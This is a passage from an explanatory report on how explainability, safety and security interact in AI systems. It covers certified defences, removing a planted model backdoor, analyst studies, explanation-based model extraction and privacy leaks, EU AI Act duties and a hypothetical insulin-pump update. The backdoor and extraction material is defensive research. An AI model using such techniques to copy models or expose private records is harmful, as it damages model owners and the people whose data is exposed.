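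However, keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection. Attackers can develop prompts on a model with public weights, and some of these prompts also work on models whose weights are secret. So a developer who publishes nothing may still face attackers who know a good deal about how its model behaves.

In AI, the principle is most useful for checking which defences depend on secrecy. Engineers can then ask how long the secret is likely to last and what would happen if it got out. The decision to publish a model also depends on the private data in it, the harm it could help people do, and the benefits of letting outsiders examine it.

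### A guarantee that comes from counting answers

Few defences for machine learning have been proven to meet Kerckhoffs's standard. Randomised smoothing is an exception because it gives certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a certain limit can alter the model's answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, and it does not require an explanation of how the model works.

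Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its best-known form in 2019. Instead of running a classifier once on an input, the software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then returns the most common answer. Suppose that this answer comes up with probability p, which is more than a half, and that the noise in each feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no change to the input that is smaller than R can alter the result:

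$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. The size of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in each coordinate.

The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that an answer with a clear majority in one must also have a majority in the other.

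The readable classifier can serve as a check. With σ = 0.5, the noisy copies' scores average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(9 + 4 + 1), or about 1.87, so about 86% of the copies score above 0. The formula then gives R = 0.5 × 1.07, or about 0.53.

Someone who can read the weights can calculate the same distance directly. The score falls fastest when all three features change in proportion to their weights, and it reaches 0 after a distance of 2/√14, also about 0.53. A tester without access to the weights could therefore get the same result by counting answers. The two methods agree exactly for a linear classifier like this one, but for most other models the guaranteed distance is shorter than the true one. A tester also has to estimate p from a sample, which leaves a small chance, set in advance, that the guarantee is wrong.

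The method also works on large image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified against changes of size 0.5 for 49% of the pictures. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise before classifying each picture. Later work may have improved on that.

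A change of size 0.5 is small. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a change of that size spread evenly over them would shift each by about 0.0013, which nobody would notice. A sticker covering 1% of the picture and changing every number beneath it by 0.5 would be a change of size 19, far outside the guarantee. Attackers can use stickers in practice. Vassilev and colleagues mention an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs fooled a classifier.

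Randomised smoothing can thus give a system some security without anyone explaining its model. It also shows why a guarantee needs a threat model. The proof holds for every attacker whose changes are small in this particular sense, and a car maker has to decide whether those are the attackers to worry about. The classifier must also run many times for each picture, and it usually becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. Formal verification, which proves guarantees directly from a network's weights, so far requires too much computation for very large models.

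Differential privacy offers a comparable guarantee for training data, which also doesn't require anyone to understand what the model learned. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what an observer sees, typically by adding noise during training. With the privacy parameter ε, including a record can make any given result more likely by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%, so an attacker learns very little about whether a named patient was in the data.

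This guarantee covers the data but not the model, which an attacker could still copy. The guarantee can also be very weak in practice. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which would allow a factor of more than 300 million. The actual privacy may be much better than that, so they recommend supplementing the mathematics with test attacks.

### Removing tampering without finding it

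Smoothing protects a model from changes to its inputs, but an attacker might have tampered with the model itself. In 2022, Goldwasser and three other researchers proved that some tampering is practically impossible to detect, even for someone with full access to the model. A buyer who can't detect the tampering may still be able to remove its effects.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences for tasks whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns. In a simplified example, the correct answer is always proportional to the input. The buyer doesn't know that the ratio is 5, and so wants a model to supply the answers. A dishonest supplier delivers a model that is right for nearly every number but answers 0 for the input 7, where the correct answer is 35.

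To get the answer for 7 without querying the model on 7, the buyer picks a random number, such as 12, and queries the model on 12 and on 7 + 12 = 19. The model returns 60 and 95. Because the correct answers are proportional to the inputs, 95 − 60 = 35 must be the correct answer for 7.

The method works for any input, so the buyer doesn't need to know that the fault was planted at 7. If the random numbers come from a wide enough range, both questions will almost always avoid the faulty inputs. If the model is wrong for 1% of such questions, a single attempt goes wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts reduces the chance of a mistake to about 0.1%.

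The buyer here needs to know that the correct answers follow the pattern, and ordinary tests must show that the model is right for most inputs. The buyer doesn't need to see the model's weights, and nobody has explained the fault, located it, or even established that it exists.

The first of these assumptions is unusually hard to attack. According to Pavlovic and Seidel, attackers look for assumptions they can make false. The supplier would struggle to do that here, because it can change the model but not the relationship between the questions and their correct answers. Nobody knows of such a simple pattern for ranking patients or summarising their letters, so a hospital can't yet protect its triage tool or its assistant this way.

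## Explanations in the hands of defenders and attackers

Hospitals can't yet automatically remove the effects of tampering from their AI systems, so their staff have to watch for attacks and work out what happened. Explanations can help with both, but attackers may be able to read them too.

### Security as something to explain

Viganò and Magazzeni (2018), in *Explainable Security*, propose a field of research on explaining security. They organise it around six questions:

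- Who explains, and to whom? A system has designers, users, analysts who look for weaknesses, defenders who protect it, and attackers.
- What do they explain? It could be how the system works, what it should protect, its threat model, a known attack or a countermeasure.
- Where do people find the explanation? Few read a privacy policy, so Viganò and Magazzeni would prefer to attach explanations to the system itself.
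- When do people need it? They may need it at any stage, from design to replacement.
- Why explain? Explanations can give people confidence in a system, help them use it correctly and let them check it.
- How? One can use words, diagrams, formal proofs or even games.

Software engineers already define explainability in terms of an aspect, an audience and a context. Counting attackers as an audience is an unusual addition. Suppose a service asks for a fingerprint as well as a password. The designer explains to users why the extra step is worth the trouble, and an analyst who finds a weakness explains it to the designer. Two criminals who each attack one of the checks also have to explain their plans to each other.

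Viganò and Magazzeni present their proposal as a new paradigm in security research. They place explanation within security, which is the reverse of the subset claim. Their proposal doesn't make threat modelling part of explaining, because somebody has to write a threat model before anyone can explain it.

They also point out that an explanation can make a system less secure. In a version of their example, a stranger tries to log in to a clinic's website as a neighbour. If the site replies that the password is wrong, the stranger learns that the neighbour is a patient there. A vaguer reply would protect the neighbour but would be less useful to a patient who had mistyped an email address.

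### Helping analysts judge alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts decide which of many automatic alarms are real. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases based on its own alarms. In one case, a routine scan for weaknesses looked like an attack. The analysts' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Expertise and confidence didn't predict who would explain a case correctly.

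People can evidently make good security decisions without a correct explanation, at least in these six cases. Moosmann and colleagues still want software that helps analysts understand why a decision is right, because analysts may have to justify it to customers. Their study didn't test whether such software would work.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendations. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

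| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| A short explanation in words | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| The system's confidence, with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The form of an explanation seems to matter, and the more useful forms took more effort. But everyone in the experiment had some form of explanation, so it can't show how much explanations help overall. Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. The study is small, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

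*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity used AI to help decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Explanations didn't improve their performance or add to their perceived workload. They did lower trust, perhaps because participants had their own criteria and could now see where the AI's differed. The lower trust doesn't seem to have helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes, since their performance didn't improve.

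### Microsoft's phishing experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts reports of phishing emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The control group saw the emails in random order without AI. An informed group first saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, along with its verdicts, short reasons and typical accuracy. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the informed group but didn't know about the agent.

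Bono then calculated what would happen if analysts checked only the emails that the agent called malicious. With an agent that made no mistakes, the informed group would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of the gain would come from having fewer emails to check, and 17% from knowing the agent's verdicts and reasons. With a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the informed group would find 3.1 times as many per minute as the control group.

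The experiment also included deliberate mistakes, with the agent appearing to clear one malicious email in each queue and giving a plausible reason. Analysts in the informed group missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups didn't clearly differ. The informed analysts saw verdicts and reasons together, so the trial can't show whether the reasons made them less careful. Such an effect is plausible, since analysts in another study, *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

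Bono recommends that analysts stop checking emails the agent clears, because they usually agreed with the agent on those emails. Even when the agent missed a fifth of malicious emails, Bono found no clear fall in the share that the agent and analysts caught together. But that result is an average over a sample of ordinary reports. An attacker who found a kind of email that the agent always cleared could send it repeatedly, and no analyst would look at it. Microsoft ran this trial of its own product, so an independent trial would be valuable.

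These results don't support a general claim that explanations make analysts better at their jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations are most useful when they fit into analysts' existing work. Often their form doesn't match how analysts think about attacks, or they slow down a live investigation. Researchers also seldom ask analysts about the explanations. Only 14% of the work that Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey) included a user study.

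### Finding out what a detector relies on

Explanations can also help the people who build detectors. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) tests classifiers that recognise malicious software. Attackers often "pack" malicious software, which compresses it and hides its contents, but harmless programs can be packed too. The researchers deliberately trained their classifiers on a collection in which all of the malicious files and none of the harmless ones were packed.

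An explanation method called TRUSTEE showed that the classifiers relied most on a short string of characters from the digital certificates that identify a file's publisher. The string was common in the harmless files but mostly missing from the packed ones. The classifiers had therefore learned a side effect of packing and signing files, which is weak evidence of whether a program is malicious. They would still have scored well on more tests with equally unbalanced files. Someone who knows about the shortcut can add packed harmless files to the training data to reduce the imbalance. However, the researchers had planted the pattern themselves, and the method might do less well on one that nobody expected.

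Explanation methods can also disagree about which features matter. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in another *SoK*, tried nine methods on system logs, malicious software and manipulated images, and found large disagreements. A designer who consulted only one method might therefore remove a harmless feature and leave the faulty one. Security experts also found the explanations hard to use.

An explanation can even seem to identify a culprit when it has only picked out an unusual person. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) used simulated workplace records to examine detectors of employees who misuse their access. A language model learns to predict ordinary workers' records, and days it predicts badly get a high score. But the records contain personal details as well as activities, and the score counted both.

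When Angdembay scored only the activities, the probability that a day of misuse scored higher than an ordinary day by the same worker rose from 0.684 to 0.851 (guessing would give 0.5). The original score had partly reflected who the workers were, which matters to an employee under suspicion.

Angdembay also tested an explanation based on five internal features that were especially active on days of misuse. Removing them made the model worse at predicting what workers did, so the model was using them. But the effect was no larger on days of misuse than on comparable ordinary days, so calling them "insider features" would be misleading.

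The measured effect also depended on what the researcher compared the removal with. There are two standard choices for this comparison, and in 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18% of the way from one to the other cut the effect by at least 58% or reversed it. These results concern simulated workers, but they are a good reason to test an explanation before using it against a real worker.

### Reconstructing an attack

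After a break-in, investigators want to know how the attacker got in and what they did next. Some detectors analyze provenance records, which track events such as one program starting another or opening a file. *PROVEX* (2025) describes explanations that pick out the connections in these records most relevant to a detector's alarm. This could give investigators a short trail to follow through a very large set of records. But *PROVEX* has not yet compared its explanations with randomly chosen connections or tested them with analysts, so it's unclear how much time they would save.

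Explanations can matter in court too. Nadeem and colleagues note that courts don't accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case.

Explaining why a detector raised an alarm does not necessarily explain the attack. Suppose the detector reacted because someone copied files at three in the morning. That explanation may be faithful, but the attacker could have got in a month earlier with a stolen password, and investigators would have to find that out from other records.

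### Counting what an explanation gives away

An explanation that shows a defender how a model works can show an attacker the same thing. The simplest case is a linear model, which adds up d weighted features and a bias b:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

An attacker needed four scores to work out the readable classifier with three features. In general, it takes d + 1 queries to find the weights and the bias from scores alone, because each score gives one equation. A gradient explanation reports how fast the score changes with each feature, and for this model it is simply the list of weights:

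$$\nabla s(x) = (w_1, w_2, \dots, w_d)$$

One exact gradient explanation therefore reveals all d weights. If the service also gives the score for that input, an attacker can find the bias by subtraction. One such query replaces 11 queries without explanations for a model with 10 features, and 150,001 for a model that takes a picture made up of 150,000 numbers.

Either way, the same number of values is revealed, since the gradient contains d values and the score adds one. But limiting queries, a common defence against copying, protects the model much less when a single answer contains so much. The leak is smaller if the explanation is approximate. For a more complicated model, one gradient describes only the behaviour near one input.

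Even then, gradients can save an attacker a lot of work. In another *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) cite an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A copy of the network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when the queries returned only the network's answers.

### Models, private details and training data

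Oksuz and colleagues review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In 13 of them, the aim is to copy the model. Nine try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, and four try to reconstruct private information. (One study belongs to two of these groups.)

The refused loan shows how an explanation can reveal private information. The applicant's debts contributed −12 points to the difference from the average applicant. The lender subtracts 3 points for every £1,000 of debt, and the average debt is £8,000. Anyone who knows this can calculate from the −12 that the applicant owes £12,000, and can work out the applicant's income and missed payments the same way. The explanation contains no sums of money, but a stranger who found it could learn almost as much from it as from the application form.

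Oksuz and colleagues report a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that an attacker can recover private inputs exactly from exact SHAP values when the model is a linear regression. For other models the recovery is approximate, but Luo and colleagues demonstrated it on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attack can expose people whose data was not used in training, so protecting the training data doesn't help them.

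Explanations can also reveal information that the model never received. Duddu and Boutet could infer people's race or sex from explanations even when these attributes were left out of the data, because other features were related to them.

The risk that explanations pose to training data varies a lot. In an experiment on brain recordings, counterfactual explanations raised an attack's accuracy in identifying training records from 58% to 77%. On home-loan data, a related attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues identified about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not in it. In several other settings, it did little better than chance. An attack that identifies only a few people can still matter to them, particularly if the training data comes from a clinic.

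Oksuz and colleagues find six roles that explanations play in these attacks. An explanation can reveal gradients directly, show where a model's decision changes, help an attacker choose the next query, or provide extra data for training a copy of the model. It can also differ statistically between people in the training data and others, or contain enough information to reconstruct a private input. No kind of explanation is dangerous in every role, so a hospital can't make its system secure just by choosing SHAP over counterfactuals, or the reverse.

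### Who receives the explanation

Whether an explanation exposes anything depends on who gets it and what they already know. A nurse can usually see a patient's age and heart rate, so an explanation that mentions them reveals nothing new to the nurse. The same explanation might reveal something new to the patient's employer if someone forwards it.

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an attacker can get an explanation. The hospital examples here are invented:

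| How the attacker gets it | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The system provides it | An employee enters invented patients and collects the explanations | Less detailed explanations and limits for each user |
| The attacker works it out | A user compares many rankings and builds an explanation from them | Protecting the predictions as well |
| Someone else's explanation leaks | A report about a patient goes to the wrong address | Encryption, access controls and deleting old reports |
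| The attacker has inside access | A contractor can see the training files | Restricting access to those files |
| The owner publishes a simplified model | The hospital releases a small model that imitates its triage tool | Checking for leaks before publication |

A hospital that turns off explanations therefore doesn't remove the whole risk, because users may still be able to infer the explanations from predictions. It needs a threat model to identify which of these situations it faces and choose sensible defences. Explanations also need protection against tampering, because attackers can manipulate them to mislead the people who rely on them, as Pachl, Langer and colleagues show in *A View on Vulnerabilites*.

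### What protection costs

One defence is to make an explanation less precise. If the lender rounded every contribution to the nearest 10 points, the explanation would reveal only that the applicant's debts were between about £9,700 and £13,000. But the applicant would see −10 for each of income, debt and missed payments, and would no longer know that debt had counted most.

A lender could also give fewer counterfactuals. Varied counterfactuals help an applicant choose a realistic way to get the loan, but they also make the model easier to copy. If the lender said only that an income of £47,000 would have been enough, it would reveal less about the model. But the applicant wouldn't learn that reducing their debts to £4,000 would also have worked, and might have been easier.

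*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences against attacks that infer sensitive attributes from explanations: replacing the training data with artificial data, training the model with differential privacy, and adding noise to the finished explanations. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% while the model stayed useful and the explanations stayed good, which is encouraging but leaves about half the risk in place.

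Other defences vary widely in their results. Oksuz and colleagues cite one study in which trimming explanations, hiding parts of them and adding noise reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. In another study, a simple change to the explanations altered the accuracy of a copied model by no more than 0.65 percentage points, so even a change that readers can easily see may leave an attacker with enough information to copy the model.

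Differential privacy has a firmer mathematical basis. If a model is trained with it, an explanation calculated only from that model can't weaken the guarantee for the training records. But the guarantee doesn't cover a new patient's record, which isn't in the training data, so an explanation could still reveal it. Oksuz and colleagues report that practical versions can badly reduce both a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

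Engineers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle already assume that attackers know how a model works, so a leak that lets someone copy the model may cost its owner money without making an attack much easier than the engineers had planned for. Leaking a patient's diagnosis, however, harms the patient whatever the engineers assumed.

### Whether the conflict refutes the subset claim

The same explanation can make a system both safer and less secure. Doctors could find the dangerous asthma rule in the readable pneumonia model by looking at its graphs. But those graphs are essentially the model itself, so anyone who has them can copy it. Publishing them would help patients by exposing the mistake, but it would also harm security if the hospital wanted to keep the model confidential.

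This looks like evidence against the claim that security is part of explainability. If it were, we might expect a better explanation to make a system more secure, or at least no less secure.

That conclusion would be hasty, because a whole can improve while one of its parts gets worse. A pupil who spends less time on mathematics and more on history may get a better average but a worse mathematics mark. Someone who defines explainability to include security could likewise say that publishing the graphs improved one part of explainability and damaged another, so that definition is compatible with a conflict in practice.

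The conflict may also disappear if only the right people get the explanation. A hospital could show the graphs only to its doctors and security engineers. Someone who thinks that showing a system is secure means explaining it can easily accept this restriction. A bank's engineers need to understand the vault before they can call it secure, but the bank can still keep the plans from burglars.

This reply works for the claim about how people show that a system is secure, but not for the claim that every explainable system is secure, because the published email filter is still a counterexample. The reply also requires anyone who holds the subset claim to separate people who should understand the system from people who shouldn't. The ordinary definition of explainability makes no such distinction, so a filter that a fraudster understands perfectly is explainable to that fraudster.

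The defender could narrow the definition to count only explanations given to trustworthy people. But the hospital would still need a threat model to work out whom it can trust, what they could do with the graphs and how the graphs might leak.

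## Designing a system that must be explainable, safe and secure

A company that builds medical AI has to make its product explainable, safe and secure. European law sets requirements for all three, and a measure that meets one requirement can make another harder to meet.

### Requirements in law and standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems. These include many medical devices, as well as systems for listed uses such as emergency triage and credit scoring. The Act spreads the requirements over separate articles:

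- Article 13 requires transparency. The provider, which supplies the system, must design it so that the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it, can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to notice problems, disregard the output and stop the system.
- Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including defences against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data.
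- Article 86 gives some people the right to an explanation of a decision that affects them.

Each of these articles covers more than safety. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and human oversight serves the same purpose.

The instructions under Article 13 must state how accurate, robust and secure the system is, and describe known circumstances in which it could endanger people. The provider can report this only after the safety and security work is done.

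The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as separate risks. It also repeats a rule from another law, the Cyber Resilience Act. A product that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as the two overlap. The provider still has to make the output interpretable under Article 13, so European law lets a company deal with security and transparency separately. (Makers of medical devices can't use this shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.)

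The amendment also postponed Articles 13 to 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other products covered by certain EU product laws. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted providers to meet the high-risk requirements through medical device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Legislators refused, as Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. But the European Commission can limit individual requirements where medical device law already protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

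The right to an explanation seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended *Article 113* postpones only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, and *Article 86*, which sets out the right, is in a later chapter, under remedies. But the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

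The right is also narrow. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a listed system's output and that significantly affect someone (wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Someone whose bank used AI to refuse them a loan could ask for an explanation, but someone with an insulin pump probably couldn't, because the pump is high-risk as a medical device and not as a listed use. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. An explanation could do this without making the system safer or more secure.

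In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) also treats the properties as separate, listing "safe", "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It links them too, noting for example that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. It says that interpretability can conflict with privacy, and that organisations should balance the characteristics according to how they use the system.

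### An update for an insulin pump

*Accountable partial understanding* includes the example of a software update that fixes a security flaw in an automated insulin pump. The update might also change how the pump behaves when the sensor is unreliable, the connection drops or the patient's glucose is low. Tests that check only whether the flaw is gone would miss these changes. A hypothetical pump illustrates how engineers could look for them.

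A sensor on the patient's skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to the pump by radio. A neural network in the pump predicts how the level will change and chooses a dose of insulin, which lowers glucose. The patient may pass out from too much insulin or develop ketoacidosis after several hours of too little. A separate program limits the total dose per hour, like the monitor on the painkiller pump.

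The pump originally accepted any reading in the right format, so someone nearby with a radio transmitter could send false high readings and make it deliver too much insulin. The manufacturer's update adds a message authentication code to each reading, and the pump now ignores any reading without a valid code. In security tests, the updated pump rejects every false reading.

### What the update could break by accident

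The safety engineers do a hazard analysis, asking how the update could lead to a wrong dose even if nobody attacks the pump. The code makes each message longer, and longer messages are more likely to be damaged in transit. Suppose the share of lost readings rises from 2% to 10%.

When a reading is missing, the pump uses the last one it received. A five-minute gap rarely matters. But if the patient is exercising and their glucose level is falling by 0.1 mmol/L per minute, after three missing readings in a row the pump would choose a dose for a level of 7.0 mmol/L when the true level is 5.5. The extra insulin could push the patient's glucose dangerously low.

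The sensor sends 288 readings a day. If each gets lost with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of times per week that the last three readings are all missing is:

$$7 \times 288 \times p^3$$

For p = 2%, this is about 0.016, or less than once a year. For p = 10%, it is about 2. Losing readings five times as often makes a gap of three readings 125 times as common. The real figure could be higher, because readings tend to get lost together, for instance when the patient lies on the pump.

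The engineers could make the pump switch to a preset background rate of insulin after two missing readings in a row. But at a loss rate of 10%, this would happen about 20 times a week, and a patient who heard an alarm each time might start to ignore it. If the sensor sent every reading twice, the loss rate would fall to about 1% and the pump would switch about once every five weeks. This would drain the sensor's battery faster, so the engineers would also have to check the battery life.

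### What an attacker could do with the safeguards

The security engineers draw up a threat model. The possible attackers include a stranger with a radio transmitter, someone who lives with the patient and has physical access to the phone that delivers updates, and a criminal who breaks into the manufacturer's computers.

The stranger can no longer send false readings to an updated pump, but can still jam the radio so that no readings arrive. The pump then switches to the background rate, as the safety engineers intended. They might have chosen a very low rate, which is cautious for a half-hour gap but could leave the patient with far too little insulin over a whole night of jamming. The background rate therefore has to be suitable for many hours, and the alarm has to be loud enough to wake the patient.

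If an installation fails, the pump returns to the previous version so that the patient isn't left without insulin. An attacker could exploit this safeguard too, by interrupting the installation to bring back the version that accepts false readings. The engineers could instead make the pump fall back on a small program that delivers only the background rate and ignores the radio.

Both lists of dangers were necessary. The safety engineers had no reason to expect someone to jam the radio all night, and the security tests showed nothing about readings lost by accident.

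### Who needs to understand the update

The manufacturer also has to work out who needs which explanation. The patient needs to know whether automatic dosing is on, why it has stopped and what to do. The patient's doctor needs to know whether the update changes how the pump doses, because the current settings may no longer be right if it does. An assessor needs the manufacturer's claims about the pump, the tests behind them and the assumptions they depend on.

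A full account of the neural network wouldn't give the patient any of this. A dose may be missing because the sensor's signal is weak, which the network doesn't represent.

The engineers can now compare the three analyses:

| Hazard | How an attacker could cause it | Safeguard and what it needs | Explanation and what it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump delivers too much insulin | False high readings, if the pump lacks the update | An hourly limit that neither the network nor the phone can change | The doctor's record of doses can show when the patient eats and sleeps |
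| The pump uses old readings | Jamming the radio | A background rate that is suitable for a whole night | An alert on a locked phone tells bystanders about the patient's diabetes |
| The installation fails | Interrupting it | A basic program that ignores the radio | An error log shows which pumps still have the flaw |
| The patient puts off the update | False warnings that the update is dangerous | Notices that the patient can check on the pump itself | A detailed notice shows attackers how to exploit older pumps |

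Because this table starts from hazards, it leaves out attacks that don't affect the patient's insulin. For example, someone could violate the patient's privacy by copying their glucose history. The engineers therefore also have to check whether each attack in the threat model appears in the table.

Designers also need to be careful when combining the probabilities of failures. Safety engineers often use a fault tree, which starts with a harmful event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the sensor reads far too high on one day in 1,000, and the hourly limit is out of order on one day in 10,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one day in 10 million. An attack tree looks similar but starts with an attacker's goal. An attacker who could both send false readings and switch off the limit could make the two failures happen together,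 so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake.

### Stable software and urgent patches

Conflicts between safety and security are familiar from other machines that combine software with physical parts. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) presents the results of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, where a working group described two such conflicts. Frequent software updates improve security, but stable versions are better for safety, and a product may need new certification after an update. Strict checks on who can access components also improve security, but they make it harder to inspect those components for safety.

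The pump's manufacturer faces the first conflict as soon as it learns about the false readings. Suppose it expects attacks to injure one patient every ten weeks, and four more weeks of testing to prevent two injuries from faults in the update. Waiting would then allow an expected 0.4 injuries from attacks but prevent two from faults, so the manufacturer should keep testing. If someone published instructions for the attack and the manufacturer came to expect three injuries a week, waiting would allow 12, and it should release the update at once. The rate of injuries from attacks is the harder figure to estimate because it depends on what attackers decide to do.

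A gradual release can ease this conflict. If the manufacturer had overlooked the lost readings and sent the update to 500 pumps first, those pumps would have recorded about 1,000 gaps of three readings in the first week, compared with about eight without the update. The manufacturer could then have stopped the release, though the first 500 patients would have borne the risk.

Engineers can also separate the radio software from the dosing software so that they don't have to retest one whenever they change the other. This works only if they write down what each part requires from the other. In this case, the dosing software relied on receiving 98% of readings. An engineer who knew that would have tested the dosing software after changing the radio software, even though the dosing software's own code hadn't changed.

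Certification rules can make updates easier or harder. American law allows the FDA to approve a manufacturer's plan for certain future changes, so that each one doesn't need a new application. Under the amended AI Act, a type of high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A small security patch probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but a manufacturer unsure about a larger repair might put it off to keep the exemption, which would be bad for security and possibly for safety.

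### Access in an emergency

The second conflict arises if a paramedic finds the patient unconscious and needs to see the latest doses and stop the pump. A password would protect the pump against strangers, but the patient could die if the paramedic doesn't know it.

The manufacturer can settle most of this by requiring different levels of access for different actions. Anyone holding the pump could press a button to stop it and see the last few doses, but raising a dose limit would require a key from the patient's clinic. Stopping insulin is usually dangerous only after some hours, so an alarm gives the patient time to respond, whereas a large overdose is hard to reverse. Someone in the patient's home could still misuse the button, and the manufacturer would have to record this as a remaining risk.

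Engineers who investigate a fault need much more access than a paramedic does. The manufacturer could give them a key that expires after a few hours and records what they look at. If the records went to someone outside the engineering team, an intruder who stole a key would have more trouble hiding the intrusion.

Explanations raise the same kind of problem, because attackers also want the details of the flaw. The manufacturer could give them to the regulator immediately and publish them once most patients have installed the update. Until then, it should tell patients that the flaw could affect their insulin, because they have to decide how soon to install the update. Withholding the details only delays attackers, since they can compare the old and new software to find out what changed.

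### Explanations as a bridge between engineers

The Dagstuhl working group thought explainability could help with such conflicts. It observed that safety and security engineers use similar methods but have trouble understanding each other. The group proposed that they treat explanations as part of the design, with the same status as requirements and code, and maintain them throughout a system's life. A safety engineer could then base a safety case on the same explanations that a security analyst uses for a threat model.

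The group sketched a model of what an explanation involves. The model has an explainer and an explainee, each of which can be a person or a program, and they may be working at different stages of the project. The explainee asks a question, and the explainer answers it using material such as design documents, code or standards. The explainer also chooses a suitable form, such as text or a diagram. Each explanation has a purpose and some measure of its quality.

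For the pump, the safety engineers might ask what happens to a reading that arrives damaged. The security engineers would tell them, based on the authentication code's design, that the pump discards it, and would add that longer messages get damaged more often. If the two groups had talked about this before writing the update, they would have found the problem with lost readings early.

This makes the proposal attractive, but the example also shows an ambiguity in it. The group defines software explainability as how well an observer can understand the reasons behind a system's decision. The safety engineers instead needed to know how a colleague's design would affect the radio. They might have learned that from good documentation or a joint meeting, and the proposal doesn't show that a formal model of explanations would work better.

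The group published a shorter version in the University of York's *Explainability* (2019), seven months after the seminar. They had not yet formalised the model, found ways to measure the quality of explanations, or worked out how to combine explanations from different people. Neither text reports engineers trying the model on a real system.

The RobotCorp team found gaps in its safety case with the help of security guidance, which suggests that safety engineers can learn from security documents. This gives the Dagstuhl model some indirect support but doesn't test it, because the team used ordinary guidance and no shared set of explanations.

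The working group proposes using explanations to connect safety engineering and security engineering, which remain separate. The safety engineer still writes a safety case and the security analyst still writes a threat model, so the proposal does not support the claim that explaining a system could replace either one.

### Attacks on the people and programs that make the update

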